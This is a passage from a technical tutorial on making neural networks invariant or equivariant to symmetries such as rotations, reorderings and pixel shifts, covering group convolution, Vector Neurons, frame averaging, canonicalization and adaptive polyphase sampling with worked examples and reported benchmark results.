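| Network | Smoke, later times | Smoke, other simulations | Jet, later times | Jet, other regions |
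|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 1.21 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Strictly rotation-equivariant | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Relaxed | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

On smoke, where the symmetry is imperfect, the network that enforced it strictly did better than the ordinary network, and the one that relaxed it did best. In new regions of the jet, the strict network had a higher error than the ordinary one, but the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs. On ocean currents, all three kinds of network did about equally well.

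A relaxed network loses the exact guarantee and keeps only the bounds for approximate symmetry. Whether the extra accuracy is worth that loss depends on how the model will be used.

### Does the transformation act on the recorded data?

A task can have a symmetry that its data files lack. The transformations must still combine correctly and be reversible when software applies them to stored files. Some common transformations meet these conditions better than others.

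| Transformation | Effect on the stored values | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering a set | Entries change places | Yes |
| Quarter turns of a square image; cyclic shifts by whole pixels | Pixels change places | Yes |
| Rotating the coordinates of points | Arithmetic gives new coordinates | Up to rounding |
| Shifts by part of a pixel; other image rotations; rescaling | Software estimates values between pixels | No |
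| Turning a photographed object in depth | No operation on the image gives the new view | No such action exists |

Estimating values between pixels is called *interpolation*. Suppose we shift a row of four pixels, (0, 1, 0, 0), whose ends wrap round, right by half a pixel by averaging each pixel with its left neighbor. The result is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and a second half-pixel shift gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25). A whole-pixel shift gives (0, 0, 1, 0), so two half-pixel shifts don't equal one whole-pixel shift. A half-pixel shift can't always be undone either, since the same averaging turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into four zeros. Such errors also arise inside networks, and better interpolation reduces them.

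One experiment can mix exact and inexact transformations. Dinh and Deny shifted their digits by multiples of two pixels with wrapped edges, and these shifts are exact. They also rotated the digits in steps of 36°, but only two of the ten resulting angles, 0° and 180°, are exact, because the others don't map every pixel onto a pixel.

### Objects turned in depth

Turning an object in depth hides some surfaces and reveals others. A photo of a mug with its handle hidden at the back is identical to a photo of a cup of the same shape with no handle. If both objects make a half turn, the new photos differ because only one shows a handle. No operation on images can reproduce this rotation, because it would have to turn the same photo into two different ones. Howell, Klee and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations*, point out more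 generally that three-dimensional rotations have no natural action on a flat image. Their networks for estimating an object's pose instead build in consistency under rotations within the image plane.

Changing the sensor can sometimes restore the symmetry in the recorded data. Wang, Park and colleagues note that when a camera looks straight down at a table, turning the objects on the table also rotates the image. With a tilted camera, turning the objects changes the image in a way that rotating it doesn't reproduce. Three-dimensional coordinates avoid this problem if they cover the whole object. A scan from one side does not, because turning the object can expose surface that the first scan missed, and rotating the scanned points doesn't add it.

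Without a built-in symmetry, recognition from unusual viewpoints depends on what the model has learned. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and networks computer-generated objects with two possible names for each, so guessing would score 50%. Five leading image networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on turned ones. People scored 98.9% on the turned objects with unlimited viewing time, but 69.8% when they saw each picture for 40 milliseconds. Many of the hardest pictures had the object's long axis pointing at the viewer or hid an identifying detail, such as a watch face.

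The researchers had chosen nearly half of the turned pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On the rest, the five networks averaged 80.0%, far below their score on upright pictures. Ollikka and colleagues also cite Abbas and Deny, who found that networks trained on rotated images handle rotation in the image plane well but still do poorly on rotation in depth.

Models that handle both images and text varied widely in the same test. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% on turned objects, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, close to the human score. Those models date from 2024. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) later showed that a network with no built-in geometry can perform about as well as people on a 3D shape task. The network, VGGT, learned from sets of photographs of the same scene. It had to pick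 the odd one out from two views of one object and one view of another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which processes each image separately, scored 28.5.

A model that succeeds at one task involving rotation may fail at another. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open vision-language models were 84.2% accurate at judging whether an object had turned. When they had to judge the angle against a threshold of 90°, their accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 33.3% for chance and 93.3% for people. These scores apply only to the objects and views tested.

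### A checklist before building

1. Write down the group, what each transformation does to an input, and what it should do to the answer.
2. Look for transformed inputs that can occur with a different answer. Estimate how common they are and calculate the lower bound on the error.
3. List every direction that stays fixed when the object turns, such as gravity, a field or the top of the picture. Add each one as an input that also transforms, or keep only the transformations that leave it unchanged.
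4. If possible, turn the real object and measure again. Compare the new answer with the one that the symmetry predicts.
5. Transform a stored file and then undo the transformation. If the values do not return to the originals, up to rounding, the exact guarantee does not cover that transformation.
6. Compare a file transformed by software with a new recording of the transformed object. Large differences mean that the sensor, the lighting or a hidden surface has broken the symmetry.

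## Ways to make a model exactly invariant or equivariant

When the task and the recorded data both have the symmetry, a developer can build it into a model in four ways. They can make every layer equivariant, feed the model only quantities that the transformations leave unchanged, average an ordinary model's output over transformed copies of the input, or move each input to a standard pose first. All four can make f(gx) = f(x) hold exactly. The methods differ in running time, in the information they keep, and in how the model responds to small errors in its input.

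### Equivariant layers

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. If every layer is equivariant, so is the whole network, because f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)) for any two successive layers f₁ and f₂. Adding an invariant last layer makes the whole network invariant. Wang and colleagues point out that the group has to act on the hidden layers too, so the developer must decide how the values in those layers change when g acts on the input.

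Sets are the simplest case. If a network applies the same function to every member of a set and adds up the results, its output does not depend on the order of the members. PointNet, a common network for point clouds, works this way but takes the largest value instead of the sum.

### Group convolution for quarter-turns

An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. Shifting the image shifts the output because the filter is the same everywhere, but rotating the image does not simply rotate the output, because the filter doesn't rotate with it. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) therefore applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and keeps all four results.

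Suppose a two-by-two image has pixels (3, 1, 0, 0), read clockwise, and the filter is (1, 2, 0, 0). Quarter-turns of the filter give (0, 1, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the image by each of the four versions pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives (5, 1, 0, 6). Rotating the image by a quarter-turn changes its pixels to (0, 3, 1, 0) and the results to (6, 5, 1, 0), which are the same four numbers with the last moved to the front. The maximum is 6 in both cases, so a last layer that takes the maximum gives an output that is invariant to quarter-turns.

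In general, the first layer computes

[x ⋆ w](g) = Σₚ x(p) w(g⁻¹p),

where x is the image, w is the filter, p runs over the pixels and g⁻¹ undoes g. Here g can be any combination of a shift and a quarter-turn. The output has one value for each g, not one for each pixel, so the filters of later layers also need a weight for each member of the group:

[x ⋆ w](g) = Σₕ x(h) w(g⁻¹h).

To check that this is equivariant, transform the layer's input by u, so that its value at h becomes x(u⁻¹h). The output at g is now the sum of x(u⁻¹h) w(g⁻¹h) over all h. Write h = uk. As h runs through the group, so does k, and the sum becomes

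Σₖ x(k) w(g⁻¹uk) = Σₖ x(k) w((u⁻¹g)⁻¹k) = [x ⋆ w](u⁻¹g).

This is the original output transformed by u. In the example, a second filter (1, −1, 0, 0) turns (5, 1, 0, 6) into (4, 1, −6, 1) and (6, 5, 1, 0) into (1, 4, 1, −6), so the numbers have again moved one place. A ReLU keeps the symmetry because it acts on each number separately, replacing negative numbers with zero, and doesn't move any of them.

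Most layers add a learned constant, called a bias, to their results, and all four orientations must share the same bias to preserve the invariance. If the bias added 1 to the upright result only, (5, 1, 0, 6) would become (6, 1, 0, 6) and (6, 5, 1, 0) would become (7, 5, 1, 0), so the maxima, both 6 before, would be 6 and 7. The same rule applies to the learned scale and offset in batch normalization, a step that standardizes a layer's values. Layers that skip positions keep only part of the shift symmetry, as the next section explains.

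Training cannot destroy the symmetry, because the network stores one filter and computes the other three from it, so any update changes all four together. If the network instead stored four separate filters that started as rotated copies of each other, training on upright images would update each one differently, and they would stop being rotated copies.

Enlarging the set of filters adds computation. Cohen and Welling say the layer needs roughly as much as an ordinary layer with that many filters. On a collection of randomly rotated handwritten digits, their network had an error of 2.28%, compared with 5.03% for an ordinary network with about as many weights. The training digits already included every angle, so the lower error reflects better learning from limited data and is not evidence about unseen rotations.

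*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (Kundu and Kondor, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, every equivariant linear map from inputs to functions on the group compares the transformed input with a fixed filter. The exceptions are special cases, such as a layer that copies its input. A layer can't store a separate value for each of the infinitely many angles of a continuous rotation, so *steerable* convolutions use a limited number of waves to describe how a feature varies with angle. They are exactly equivariant on a continuous plane, but pixel grids introduce errors.

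For some symmetries, requiring every layer to be equivariant restricts the network too much. Wang and colleagues wanted networks that respect the addition of a constant velocity to a whole fluid flow. They prove that if every convolution with its activation function is equivariant to this change, the network can compute only weighted sums plus a constant, which is far too simple for turbulence. They instead subtract the mean of each small patch before the layer and add it back afterward.

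### Vector Neurons for rotations in space

*Vector Neurons* (2021) handles every 3D rotation by making each neuron a 3D vector instead of a single number. A layer with C neurons is then a C × 3 matrix V, and rotating the input by R changes V to VR.

The linear layer multiplies V on the left by a matrix of weights W. Since W(VR) = (WV)R, it is equivariant for every W. The weights mix vectors with one another but never mix the three coordinates. The layer cannot have a bias, because a constant vector would not rotate with the input.

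An ordinary ReLU would break the symmetry. It changes the vector (1, −1, 0) to (1, 0, 0), and a quarter-turn about the vertical axis then gives (0, 1, 0). If the quarter-turn comes first, the vector becomes (1, 1, 0) and the ReLU leaves it alone. Litany and colleagues replace the fixed coordinate axes with a direction that the layer computes from its input. For each output neuron, two learned rows of weights, W and U, give the vectors q = WV and k = UV. The output is q if the dot product q·k is zero or positive. Otherwise the layer removes the part of q that lies along k:

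q − (q·k / |k|²) k.

A rotation turns q into qR and k into kR. The dot product does not change, because (qR)(kR)ᵀ = qRRᵀkᵀ = qkᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and RRᵀ is the identity matrix for any rotation. The same case of the rule therefore applies, and the output turns with the input. For example, if q = (1, −1, 0) and k = (0, 2, 0), their dot product is −2 and the output is (1, 0, 0). After a quarter-turn, q = (1, 1, 0) and k = (−2, 0, 0). Their dot product is still −2, and the output is (0, 1, 0), which is the original output after the same quarter-turn.

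To finish with an invariant result, the network multiplies V by the transpose of another equivariant matrix T:

(VR)(TR)ᵀ = VRRᵀTᵀ = VTᵀ.

A small Vector Neuron network computes T, whose three rows are directions that turn with the object. The product VTᵀ gives the coordinates of the vectors in V along these directions, so it is invariant. With 100 vectors, VTᵀ contains 300 numbers. The product VVᵀ is also invariant but contains 10,000. The lengths of the vectors take only 100 numbers but leave out the angles between them.

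These checks use only the fact that RRᵀ is the identity, which is also true of reflections. The network therefore gives the same invariant output for a molecule and its mirror image, which is a problem if the two have different effects in the body.

### Invariant input features

A developer can avoid special layers by computing quantities that the group leaves unchanged and giving only those to an ordinary network. If φ(gx) = φ(x), then f(φ(gx)) = f(φ(x)) for any network f. For molecules, these quantities are usually the distances between atoms.

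The danger is that two different inputs may have the same features, in which case no amount of training can separate them. Consider two sets of four points:

- (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), the corners of a trapezoid;
- (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the corners of a kite.

The trapezoid and the kite have the same six distances between their points, which are 2, 4, √2, √2, √10 and √10. A model that receives only this list must give both shapes the same answer. Recording which pair of points each distance belongs to distinguishes them, but 1,000 points have 499,500 pairs. Even the complete table is the same for an object and its mirror image. A signed volume can distinguish these because its sign changes under reflection.

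Distances also do not depend on which way an object faces, so the network cannot directly predict a vector such as the force on an atom. Instead, it can predict weights for the vectors between atoms and take their weighted sum. The weights are invariant and the vectors rotate with the molecule, so the sum rotates too.

A network can lose the same kind of information when its inner layers become invariant too soon. Cohen and Welling tested a version of their network that took the maximum over the four orientations after every layer. Its error on rotated digits was 3.21%, compared with 2.28% when the network took the maximum only at the last stage. Once a layer has discarded the orientation of two pen strokes, later layers cannot use the strokes' relative orientation to recognize the digit.

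### Averaging over the group

Any model φ becomes invariant if we average its output over all transformed copies of the input:

f(x) = (1/|G|) Σ φ(g⁻¹x),

where g runs over the group and |G| is the number of its members. Replacing x by hx changes each term to φ(g⁻¹hx). As g runs through the group, g⁻¹h also takes every value once, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. For an equivariant output, each term becomes g φ(g⁻¹x).

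The quadratic model from the first section shows why the averaging should take place during training as well. Averaging a·x₁² + b·x₂² + c·x₁x₂ over the four quarter-turns gives

((a + b)/2)·(x₁² + x₂²).

Suppose training on the horizontal axis left the ordinary model with a = 1, b = −5 and c = 40. Averaging it afterward gives −2(x₁² + x₂²), which is invariant. But it predicts −8 at (2, 0), where the original model correctly predicted 4. If we instead average the model from the start of training, fitting the single point (1, 0) with value 1 sets (a + b)/2 to 1, and the predictions are right everywhere.

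Averaging a model's outputs over a set of transformations requires one run of the model per transformation for each prediction. This is practical for the four quarter-turns, but not for every ordering of even a small set, or for every rotation. Developers often average over a random sample instead, which gives only approximate invariance. For example, if φ(x) = x₁² and a point is at distance 2 from the origin, the average over all rotations is exactly 2. An average over ten random angles typically has an error of about 0.45, and a rotated copy of the point generally gets a different value. Using 100 times as many angles reduces the typical error only by a factor of ten.

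### Averaging over a few chosen transformations

*Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (Puny, Atzmon and colleagues, 2021) proves that averaging a model over a small, input-dependent set of transformations can make it exactly invariant or equivariant. The set F(x), called a *frame*, must satisfy F(hx) = hF(x), so that transforming the input by h also transforms every member of its frame by h.

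The model's output at hx is the average of φ(g⁻¹hx) over all g in F(hx). Each such g has the form hk, with k in F(x), so g⁻¹hx = k⁻¹h⁻¹hx = k⁻¹x. The model therefore averages the same terms at hx as at x, and its outputs are equal.

For point clouds, Puny and colleagues build the frame from the *principal axes*. They move the center of the cloud to the origin, then find the direction in which the points spread out most, the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and they turn with the cloud. Each axis can point either way, which gives eight combinations in three dimensions. Four are rotations and the other four include a reflection. Averaging over the four rotations makes any network rotation-invariant, provided the spreads along the three axes all differ.

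This route keeps the strengths of the original network. Puny and colleagues trained networks to estimate which way the surface faces at each point of a mechanical part, using 10,000 parts in their original orientations. The error of DGCNN, an ordinary point-cloud network, rose from 0.070 on unrotated parts to 0.193 on rotated ones. With frame averaging, the errors were 0.067 and 0.069. A Vector Neuron version also had similar errors on both, but they were nearly twice as large, at 0.133 and 0.130.

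Frames can still be too large to average over in full when an input has many symmetries, as some graphs do, and the model must then sample again. Sampling from a good frame works much better than sampling from the whole group. In a task with two classes of graph, networks that sampled one random ordering from the whole group stayed at 50% accuracy, which is chance, while those that sampled from the frame reached 100%.

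### Canonicalization

Canonicalization goes further and runs the model on a single pose. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, write the model as

F(x) = h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹x),

where h(x) is the transformation that takes the standard pose to x, and f is an ordinary network. For an invariant output, the first h(x) drops out. The pose finder h has to be equivariant, so that h(gx) = g h(x). The input that reaches f is then

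h(gx)⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹x,

the same for gx as for x. An invariant model therefore returns the same answer, and an equivariant one returns g h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹x) = g F(x).

With this method, only h has to be equivariant, instead of the whole network, and h can be small. Kaba and colleagues predicted the motion of five charged particles with a pose finder about 20 times smaller than the main network. The mean squared error was 0.0043, compared with 0.0057 for frame averaging and 0.0107 for the main network alone. When the pose finder had random, untrained weights, the error was 0.0085. Both versions were exactly symmetric, so the choice of standard pose affects accuracy.

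Canonicalization also adds little running time. On the ModelNet40 test shapes, PointNet took 18 seconds, its canonicalized version 20 and its Vector Neuron version 30. For DGCNN, the times were 23, 25 and 39 seconds. Since f can be any network, *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) places a learned pose finder in front of pretrained networks. The paper notes that while the pose finder is still learning, it presents objects in varied poses, which also augments the training data.

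### When the standard pose is ambiguous

Turning each point cloud until its longest principal axis is horizontal leaves the direction along that axis undecided, because an axis has no front or back. Points at 3, −1 and −2 along the axis could also appear at −3, 1 and 2. A rule can choose between the two versions, for example by requiring the sum of the cubed coordinates to be positive, which selects the first because 27 − 1 − 8 = 18. When this sum is close to zero, moving one point slightly can change the sign and turn the whole cloud round.

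Equal spreads cause a worse problem, because a tiny change to the shape can then turn its standard pose by a large angle. The four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), spread out equally in every direction, so every direction is a principal axis. Stretching the square by 1% horizontally makes the horizontal axis the longest, so the standard pose has level sides. Stretching it by 1% along a diagonal instead makes that diagonal the longest axis, so the standard pose is a diamond. Matching corners of the two stretched squares are at most 0.01 apart, but the network f receives shapes that differ by a 45° turn.

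An exactly invariant model can therefore fail on a rotated input with slight noise. Suppose f was trained on horizontally stretched squares and never on a diamond. The model returns any perfect rotation of a training square to the level pose and gives the right answer. If the scanner also moves the corners by 0.01, the standard pose can become a diamond and the answer can be wrong. The noise causes this error. An invariant model satisfies F(gx + n) = F(x + g⁻¹n) for noise n, so noise on a rotated input has the same effect as equally large noise on the original. Adding noise to unrotated inputs can reveal this weakness, which a test that uses only perfectly rotated copies will miss.

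Ties between poses can also break equivariance. A quarter-turn leaves a perfect square unchanged, so any arrow that an equivariant model predicts in the square's plane must have length zero. But canonicalization chooses one of four equally good poses, and f may then return an arrow that points toward one side. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023) avoids favoring one side by choosing the pose at random, which makes the output equivariant on average but not in each run. Invariant outputs do not have this problem, because the square looks the same in all four poses.

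An input may have no standard form when two symmetries are combined. Suppose a pair of numbers keeps its meaning when both signs change, and the choice of sign must not depend on the order of the entries. Changing the signs of (−1, 1) gives (1, −1), but so does swapping its entries, so no rule can pick one sign. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) calls such inputs uncanonicalizable and allows several standard forms for one input.

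### Why a better rule cannot remove every jump

A function is *continuous* if small enough changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that no continuous canonicalization exists for rotations of two or more points in a plane, or of three or more points in space. It also shows that a discontinuous canonicalization makes the complete model discontinuous for at least some continuous networks f.

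The reason is easiest to see with two points in a plane. Lines A and B run from the center to the two points, like the hands of a clock. As B makes one full turn relative to A, the standard pose must give A a direction at every moment.

1. If B has length zero, its angle makes no difference. The pose is the same throughout, so A makes no turns.
2. If A has length almost zero, the pose has to keep B nearly still. Since B goes once round relative to A, A must make one full turn backward.
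3. Now change the lengths gradually from the first situation to the second. The number of turns that A makes is always a whole number, so it cannot pass smoothly from none to one. Somewhere the standard pose has to jump.

Reordering has the same problem. If two points on opposite sides of a center rotate around it by half a turn, they swap positions without ever meeting. A continuous rule has to keep each point in its place in the list throughout, so the list ends up reversed. But the set is the same as at the start, so it should have the same standard list. On a line, two points cannot swap positions without meeting, which is why sorting single numbers is continuous.

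Frames can also break continuity. Dym and colleagues prove that, for reordering points in two or more dimensions, the only frame that always preserves continuity is the full set of orderings. For rotations in a plane, no frame of limited size always preserves it.

Some discontinuous rules are much worse than others. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) compares them by the number of small regions needed to cover every input that can reach the network. The more regions needed, the weaker the guarantee of learning from limited data. For 100 points in a unit square and regions of radius 1/4, the paper's formulas give at most 176,851 regions for an invariant network and at least 2.5 × 10³⁰ for sorting the points from left to right. Sorting them along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that passes near every point of the square, avoids this exponential growth in the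 number of regions. These counts are used to bound the error from above, and the actual error may be much lower. For a finite group, the best and worst counts differ by at most a factor of the group's size, which is four for quarter-turns.

### Weighted frames and adaptive canonicalization

Dym and colleagues remove the jumps by averaging over several poses with weights that change smoothly. For points in a plane, they use one pose per point, turning the cloud until that point lies on the positive horizontal axis. Each pose's weight depends on its point's distance from the center as a fraction of the greatest distance, and is zero below a chosen fraction. Suppose three points lie at distances 4, 3 and 1, and the weight rises linearly from zero at half the greatest distance. The normalized weights are then 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the nearest point passes through the center, its direction is undefined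 there, but its pose has zero weight, so the output does not jump. Rotation does not change the distances, so the weighted average is still exactly invariant.

In three dimensions, their method can need n(n − 1) poses for n points, or 9,900 for a cloud of 100. Sampling the poses saves time but makes the invariance approximate again. Dym and colleagues measured this trade-off for invariance to reordering the points, using handwritten digits converted to clouds of 100 points.

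| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 25.5% |
| Sorting from left to right | 85.6% |
| Weighted frame, 1 sampled ordering | 74.2% |
| Weighted frame, 5 sampled orderings | 85.9% |
| Weighted frame, 25 sampled orderings | 88.7% |
| Average over the whole group, 25 sampled orderings | 22.6% |

Sorting is exact and needs only one run. The weighted frame needed five runs to match it and 25 to gain three percentage points.

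*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) chooses a pose separately for each class, using the rotation that gives that class its highest score. If f(x) is the network's score for a class on input x, the final score is the maximum of f(gx) over all rotations g. Rotating x first only reorders the same set of poses, so the maximum is invariant.

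A small change in the input can still make the best pose jump, but it can't make the best score jump. If the scores of two inputs differ by less than ε in every pose, their best scores also differ by less than ε. This argument holds only for the true maximum over all rotations. Lin and Levie try a finite sample of rotations and improve the best one with a few steps of gradient-based search, which can miss the maximum. The result is exact for quarter-turns, where a program can try all four, but only approximate for continuous rotations.

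### Choosing a route

Developers can combine these methods. Kaba and colleagues use a convolutional network to handle shifts, so their pose finder only has to choose a rotation. Puny and colleagues add principal-axis averaging to networks that already ignore the order of the points. This works because the center and the axes do not depend on that order. In the table, a run means one use of the ordinary network.

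| Data and task | Suitable route | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square images, quarter-turns | Group convolution | Four versions of every filter | Angles between the quarter-turns |
| Point clouds, any rotation | Vector Neuron layers | About 1.7 times the running time | Same output for mirror images |
| Small molecules, one number to predict | Distances as inputs | Grows with the square of the number of atoms | Different shapes with the same features |
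| Any network, small group | Average over the whole group | One run per transformation | Poor predictions if averaging starts only after training |
| Point clouds with clearly unequal principal axes | Frame averaging | Four runs for rotations | Jumps when two axes have nearly equal spread |
| Large or pretrained networks | Learned canonicalization | About 10% more running time in the point-cloud tests | Jumps under slight noise |
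| Noisy point clouds | Weighted frames | Up to n(n − 1) runs in three dimensions | Approximate invariance if poses are sampled |
| Lists of single numbers | Sorting | One sort and one run | Jumps if the entries are points instead of numbers |

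## Keeping the guarantee for shifted images

When an image shifts by whole pixels and wraps round the edges, the output of a convolution shifts with it. Averaging the last output over all positions (*global average pooling*) then discards the location, so the result stays the same. Researchers long assumed for this reason that convolutional networks were invariant to shifts, but most image networks break the equality by skipping pixels between layers and padding the borders with zeros. Many transformers also break it by adding position labels to the parts of an image.

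### How skipping pixels breaks the equality

A layer with a *stride* of 2 keeps only the results at every second position, which greatly reduces the computation in later layers. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, to illustrate how this skipping can break shift invariance. Take the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), whose ends wrap round, and windows of two neighbors. Before any skipping, the largest values are (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1), and a stride of 2 keeps (0, 1, 0, 1). If the signal moves one place to the left, the largest values become (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0), and the stride keeps (1, 1, 1, 1). The average rises from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling gives a different result.

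The cause is *aliasing*, in which high frequencies appear as false low frequencies when a signal is sampled too coarsely. By the sampling theorem, samples represent a signal faithfully only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. The signal (1, −1, 1, −1) alternates as fast as a row of pixels can. Sampling it with a stride of 2 gives (1, 1), which looks constant, but shifting it by one pixel first gives (−1, −1).

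A shift by a multiple of the stride keeps the guarantee, because the network then samples the same values. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) gives an example in which sampling a signal at every fourth position yields (2, 3, 5). Shifting the signal by one, two or three places changes the samples to (5, 6, 5), (2, 1, 6) or (3, 4, 4). A shift of four brings back 2, 3, 5, one place further along. In an image, the shift has to be a multiple of the stride both horizontally and vertically, so with a stride of s only one shift in s² gives the same samples. A network's total stride is the product of its layers' strides. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, at 60, so they expect exact invariance for only one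 shift in 3,600.

They also measured how often a one-pixel shift changes the predicted class, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they moved the cropping window by one pixel, the class changed for about 5% to 14% of the images, depending on the network. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the rate reached nearly 30% for some networks.

The networks had trained on random crops, so their training data did contain shifted images. Azulay and Weiss argue that such data augmentation teaches invariance only for pictures that resemble the training set. ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are nearly all centered close-ups. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted class of the test pictures most similar to the training set, but it changed the predicted class of the least similar ones up to about 30% of the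 time.

The simplest way to restore the guarantee exactly is to remove the stride. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without stride on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Its predictions did not change under shifts, even for pictures at sizes absent from training. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to the same network with stride. For larger images, the extra computation makes this impractical.

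Stride can make a network more stable if its last layers have separate weights for each position, because it shrinks the shift that reaches those layers. In such networks, Mouton and colleagues compared the outputs for CIFAR-10 images before and after shifts of up to 10 pixels, on a scale where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. Raising the total stride from 1 to 8 improved the score from 0.62 to 0.79 with pooling windows five pixels wide, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.61 with windows two pixels wide. The gain depends on neighboring values being similar and is only approximate. Global average pooling handles large shifts more directly, but Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) found in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* that a periodic error from the earlier pooling layers remains.

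### Blurring before sampling

Zhang fixes this by blurring the values before skipping any. In the example, the blur replaces each of the largest values with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbor, turning (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) into (0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75). A stride of 2 now keeps (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) from the original signal and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) from the shifted one. The samples still differ, but both sets average 0.75.

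Azulay and Weiss prove that a shift does not change the sum over the sampled positions if the sampling is fine enough for the signal. In that case, the sum is a fixed fraction of the sum over all positions, which stays the same under a shift.

The next ReLU breaks the equality. If the next layer subtracts 0.75 from every value and then replaces negative numbers with zero, the original samples become (0, 0.25, 0, 0.25), with an average of 0.125, while the shifted samples all become zero. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) show in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that even an ideal blur does not prevent this, because the two sets of samples still differ and the ReLU sets different values to zero in each.

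Blurring is still useful. Chaman and Dokmanić tested it on ImageNet with ResNet-18, a common image network. Their strongest blur raised *shift consistency*, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same after a shift, from 80.39% to 87.88%. Accuracy on unshifted images also rose, from 64.88% to 66.85%.

### Letting the image choose the sampling grid

A stride of 2 can keep either the even or the odd positions of a row, and ordinary networks always keep the same set. *Adaptive polyphase sampling*, which Chaman and Dokmanić introduced, instead calculates the norm of each set (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and keeps the set with the larger norm.

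In the example, the candidates before the shift are (0, 1, 0, 1), with norm √2, and (1, 1, 1, 1), with norm 2. The layer keeps the second. A one-pixel shift swaps the odd and even positions, so the same two candidates appear in the opposite order, possibly with their entries shifted. Shifting the entries does not change the norm, so the layer keeps (1, 1, 1, 1) again.

A stride of 2 gives four candidate sampling grids, and all channels of a layer, along with any shortcut connection that skips it, must use the same one. The sampled outputs for an image and its shifted copy are then identical except for a possible shift. The ReLU and the next convolution preserve this relationship, so the same argument applies at the next sampling layer. Global average pooling removes the remaining shift at the end.

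The proof works with any score, not just the norm, that depends only on a candidate's values and does not change when they shift. Keeping the candidate with the smallest norm also gave 100% consistency, with nearly the same accuracy. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2022) uses a small shift-invariant network to calculate the score. It also extends the method to labeling every pixel of an image, where the output should move with the input. When the labeling network enlarges its output again, it puts each value back on the grid it came from. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the same pair of layers to networks that use complex numbers.

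Chaman and Dokmanić tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with cyclic shifts of up to three pixels. Only the network with augmentation was trained on shifted images. Chaman and Dokmanić then turned the test images upside down, a change that none of the networks had been trained on.

| ResNet-18 version | Consistency, upright | Consistency, upside down | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
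| Ordinary | 90.88% | Not reported | 91.96% | Not reported |
| Trained on shifted copies | 97.84% | 84.94% | 94.22% | 44.97% |
| Strongest blur | 98.19% | 89.21% | 94.28% | 46.21% |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 100% | 100% | 93.97% | 44.79% |

Augmentation and blurring are nearly as consistent as polyphase sampling, the exact method, on familiar images, but much less consistent on unfamiliar ones. Erasing larger square patches from the test images also made networks using the other methods less consistent, while polyphase sampling stayed at 100%. It was 100% consistent even before training. But it misclassified more than half of the upside-down images, and its error rate was the same at every shift.

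The method fails when two candidates have equal norms, because the choice then depends on their order. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, polyphase sampling alone kept full consistency. Such ties broke consistency for 2 images when a moderate blur was added, and for 10 with a stronger blur. The method can also fail when a row that wraps round has an odd number of pixels, because a one-pixel shift then doesn't exactly swap the even and odd positions. Cropping the images to 30 by 30 pixels, which become 15 by 15 after one sampling layer, reduced consistency to 98.13%. The image size should therefore be divisible by the total stride. Rotations impose a separate size rule.

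Polyphase sampling costs little. One prediction took 11.9 milliseconds instead of 8.2.

### Shifts by part of a pixel

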